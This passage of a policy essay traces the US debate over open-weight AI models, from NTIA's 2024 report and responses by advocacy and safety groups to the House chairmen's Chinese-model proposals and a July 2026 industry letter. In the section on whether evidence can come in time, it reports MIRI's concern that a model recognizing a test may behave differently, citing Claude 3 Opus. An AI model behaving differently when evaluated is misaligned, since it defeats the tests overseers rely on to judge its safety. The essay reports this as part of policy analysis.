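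The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview after about five months. Epoch AI's October estimate is similar, at six to seven months. Either interval is short for a government that has not yet agreed on a response.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarized 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the AI components in a product. The chairmen also wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

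These bans would limit who may use a model based on where it came from. NTIA instead considered when the government should stop developers from publishing weights, and made the answer depend on the added risk. The House chairmen's approach can still work after a release, since a contractor can stop using a model it has already downloaded. But it would do little to stop criminals. The chairmen cited attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

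The chairmen also recommended that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models. In its 2024 fact sheet, NTIA had called for an "ongoing program" to collect and evaluate evidence about open models and act on it. More than two years later, the chairmen evidently did not think CAISI's tests were enough.

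## How open-source advocates and safety groups responded

Most of the groups that praised NTIA's report in July 2024 welcomed both the monitoring and the decision to leave open weights unrestricted. They said much less about the restrictions that monitoring might lead to.

### The report's supporters

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI, was "particularly encouraged" by the main recommendation. It approvingly quoted NTIA's advice, including the words "at this time" and the plan to collect evidence and act on it. It also praised the agency for recognizing how open models help scientists and small businesses. Its examples of useful models included IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama.

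Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for consumers and an open internet, called the report's advice to preserve openness "an important policy landmark" and welcomed plans to expand the government's capacity to monitor AI and respond flexibly. But the group's summary described monitoring "without restricting" the publication of weights, and left out NTIA's point that the government might need restrictions later.

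In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), policy director Prem Trivedi praised the report's focus on marginal risk and considered collecting evidence the right starting point for policy. The institute, part of the think tank New America, had recommended common requirements for responsible development at every degree of openness in its March submission (Open Technology Institute, 2024).

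MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, published two more reactions. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that there was "not yet enough evidence of novel risks" to justify new restrictions. Jenn Taylor Hodges of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, wanted the government to put more money and effort into open-source AI as a counterweight to the largest technology companies. Hodges did not mention monitoring in the published remarks.

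None of these five groups explicitly endorsed future restrictions, although Bankston's "not yet" does not rule them out. They conceded little by accepting the monitoring plan. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that NTIA had set "a relatively high standard" for intervention, since the added risks would have to substantially outweigh the added benefits.

Some of the supporters had lobbied Raimondo directly. On 25 March 2024, Mozilla, CDT and other civil society groups and academics wrote to her in defense of openness in AI. Two days later, CDT (2024) told NTIA that broad regulation based on "speculative risks" could sacrifice substantial benefits. It drew heavily on the history of open-source software, citing a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. Companies that build products on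 AI models had also complained to CDT in interviews that developers of closed models often changed the models or the terms of service, which made it hard for the companies to keep their products stable.

The advocates' other main argument was that few studies had shown a marginal risk. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2024) submitted a review of research on seven kinds of misuse. For six of them, the reviewers found no persuasive evidence that open models added to the risk, because the studies had not considered what people could do with existing technology or how defenses would adapt. The exception was sexual images of children, where a 2023 study had demonstrated an added risk.

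This review was a good reason to doubt confident claims of danger, but a weaker reason to be confident that open models were safe, since a study without a proper comparison cannot rule out an added risk either.

### Regulating what people do with the models

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024) that the government should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the release of weights. He was as concerned about discrimination in hiring, housing and credit as about weapons. Civil rights groups need openness to test AI systems for bias, so limiting releases could make some of these harms harder to find.

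Venzke did not want to give open models "a free pass". He proposed enforcing existing civil rights law, requiring tests and audits, and passing stronger privacy legislation. He would also ban some uses if nobody could reduce the harm, possibly including facial recognition and discriminatory hiring tools. Some of the rules would apply to developers of open models as well as to the companies that use them.

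Venzke's proposal works well for employers and banks, because regulators can identify them, victims can sue them, and a court can order them to stop. It offers much less protection against a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service, who would ignore the rules and might never face a court. It therefore addresses different harms from the ones that most worried the safety groups.

### The case for more caution

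Safety groups appear to have published very little about the finished report. O'Brien quoted none of them in his Associated Press story on the day of its release. In August, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, summarized critics' warnings about adversaries and misuse without naming the critics. It also contrasted the report with SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large models liable for certain uses and would probably have limited some open releases. Supporters of tighter rules may have put their effort into that bill, which the governor vetoed in September. The best record of the case for caution is the submissions NTIA received in the spring, before anyone knew what it would recommend.

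*NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asked for better monitoring and forecasting so that the government could predict when developers might build highly capable AI. NTIA's plan partly met this request. But the comment also asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, which NTIA declined to recommend.

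Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) focused on national security in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). Withers called a release "effectively irreversible" because a developer cannot recall the weights if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. Foreign governments might also hold secret data that would make an open model more dangerous. For example, a state could fine-tune the model for hacking with a private collection of software exploits. Withers also warned that Chinese laboratories could get around American chip controls by downloading models they lacked the resources to train.

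The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how humanity might lose control of AI, put the burden of proof on developers. It considered publishing weights appropriate only "if one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm" (MIRI, 2024). NTIA later took nearly the opposite position, requiring significant evidence of risk before restricting publication. The two standards lead to different decisions when the evidence is poor, as it was in 2024.

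The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was closer to NTIA's eventual position. The center wanted the Department of Commerce to prepare narrow export controls for models that could help someone start a pandemic, but not to impose them yet. It acknowledged that neither RAND's experiment nor a similar one by OpenAI had found a statistically significant benefit from language models, but in OpenAI's, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning. The center also warned that people could increasingly hire automated laboratories to do work that once required practical skill.

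### Whether evidence can come in time

The argument from irreversibility needs three premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Nobody can take back weights that other people have downloaded.
2. Evidence of a dangerous ability may appear only after the release.
3. Some possible harms are too great to risk even once.
4. Therefore, a government that waits for evidence may lose its only chance to prevent such a harm.

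Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that releasing a model's weights is permanent. Withers noted that an old model matters less once better ones are available. An old model does give a company less of a lead over its competitors, but if it can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so years later.

MIRI gave two reasons why evidence comes late. Users can draw new abilities out of a finished model with better prompts, further training or software that lets it work through a task in steps, and developers cannot predict all of these improvements. Tests before release may also mislead, because a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it. MIRI noted that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had already shown signs of recognizing one. NTIA, like its critics, acknowledged that evidence might come too late.

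The argument is stronger when the possible harm is greater. It is strong for a model that might help cause a pandemic, but it gives little reason to restrict one whose worst likely use is more convincing spam, because the government can respond to spam after it happens. The argument therefore favors the narrow controls that Johns Hopkins had in mind over a general limit on large models.

Opponents of restrictions replied that restrictions would also do harm. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told NTIA that they would slow innovation, reduce competition and weaken the United States against its rivals. It compared them to past attempts to control encryption and predicted that they would fail to reduce the risk.

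Groups that favored caution had an answer to NTIA's argument that a ban would hold back research. MIRI proposed that the government pay for researchers to study the inner workings of powerful models under controlled access, and Johns Hopkins suggested that independent experts could test closed models. Researchers could then gather much of the evidence before the weights were released to the public.

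But controlled access cannot fully replace a release. MIRI itself argued that wider experimentation may uncover abilities that the first testers missed. If so, a small group of approved researchers will miss some of them too. Publishing the weights would produce better evidence, but it would also make any danger permanent.

The hardest objection for the cautious side is that an American restriction does not bind developers in other countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recognized this and asked NTIA to consider whether people could get equally dangerous models from places outside the government's control. It suggested working through the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. But China is not a member, and the group's software controls exempt anything in the public domain.

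If the United States led, as Withers had assumed, it might benefit from letting other countries use American models about as good as China's or slightly better, while discouraging the release of its most advanced ones. The plan makes less sense now that the best open models are Chinese.

Withers also expected rising costs and greater secrecy to leave open models further behind. MIRI estimated a lag of about two years, so open models might match the closed models of March 2024 by early 2026. But CSET reported in August 2024 that Meta's new Llama 3.1 performed at around the level of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. This faster progress supports the argument for acting early, because it gave the government less time to find evidence. It also showed how many developers a restriction would have to reach.

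### Where the two sides agreed in 2024

The groups that wrote to Raimondo in March conceded that "there are some situations where openness may exacerbate risks from AI". CDT acknowledged that large companies can use open-source projects to strengthen their position, as Google did with its mobile operating system and browser, and that open models might not bring all the benefits of open-source software.

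On the cautious side, MIRI thought current models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it counted their value to outside researchers as an important reason to make them more open. Withers agreed that access to weights helps researchers and added that it lets companies adapt models and run them on their own computers. The Johns Hopkins authors wrote that openness could benefit public health.

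The groups therefore disagreed little over the models of 2024. If NTIA had asked only whether to restrict those models, at least two of the cautious submissions would have largely matched the advocates' answer. The disagreement was over how much proof the government should need before acting on later models.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Two years later, a much larger coalition made the advocates' case. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 initial signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI, which had argued for closed models in 2024, soon signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google and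 Amazon also signed, but Anthropic is still not on Microsoft's list. More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to help pay for shared data and testing tools. They also wanted it to keep distillation generally legal and use narrower rules to address the theft of closed models' capabilities.

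They did not explain what would make a restriction timely instead of premature. They favored protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a higher standard of evidence than NTIA's plan to act on warning signs.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Meta and Mistral publish their own models. *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, noted that the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both signed, as had the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group they founded. It added that many American startups depend on cheap Chinese models and would struggle if they had to buy from closed suppliers. The letter does not mention China, although it appeared three days after Bessent threatened Chinese developers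 with sanctions. DoorDash, another signatory, was among the companies the House committees questioned about Chinese models.

Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells closed models. These interests don't determine whether either side's arguments are sound. The letter's safety claims rest largely on a doubtful comparison with open-source software, whose code programmers can read and correct. As Withers had explained in 2024, nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read code, and the danger comes partly from what people do with a model that is working as intended. 虎嗅网 similarly objected to the letter that outsiders can test an open model but cannot understand it line by line.

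### A safety group's reply

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, responded directly to the letter in *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026. It repeated the concern about removable safeguards and rejected the idea that defenders would benefit as much as attackers. It argued that if someone used AI to release a deadly pathogen, others could use AI to develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

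This is a good answer for biology, but the signatories were writing mainly about cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Even there, defenders do not necessarily need open weights, as early access to Mythos Preview showed. However, Anthropic chose who got that access, and smaller organizations may have to wait.

In September, Simon Hedlin (2026) tried to combine the two positions in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He accepted that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, but wanted the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that it would not leave the field to China. Such models could protect ordinary companies that would otherwise use a less secure Chinese model, but would do little about criminals, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

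The White House may also ask developers to submit open models for testing before release. Its voluntary framework at first exempted open weights, but according to the Center for AI Safety, WIRED reported on 12 August that officials planned to include open models once they matched the leading closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Because releasing weights is irreversible, testing models beforehand would address the problem better than monitoring them afterwards. But the developers of the most capable open models are in China and have little reason to join a voluntary American program.
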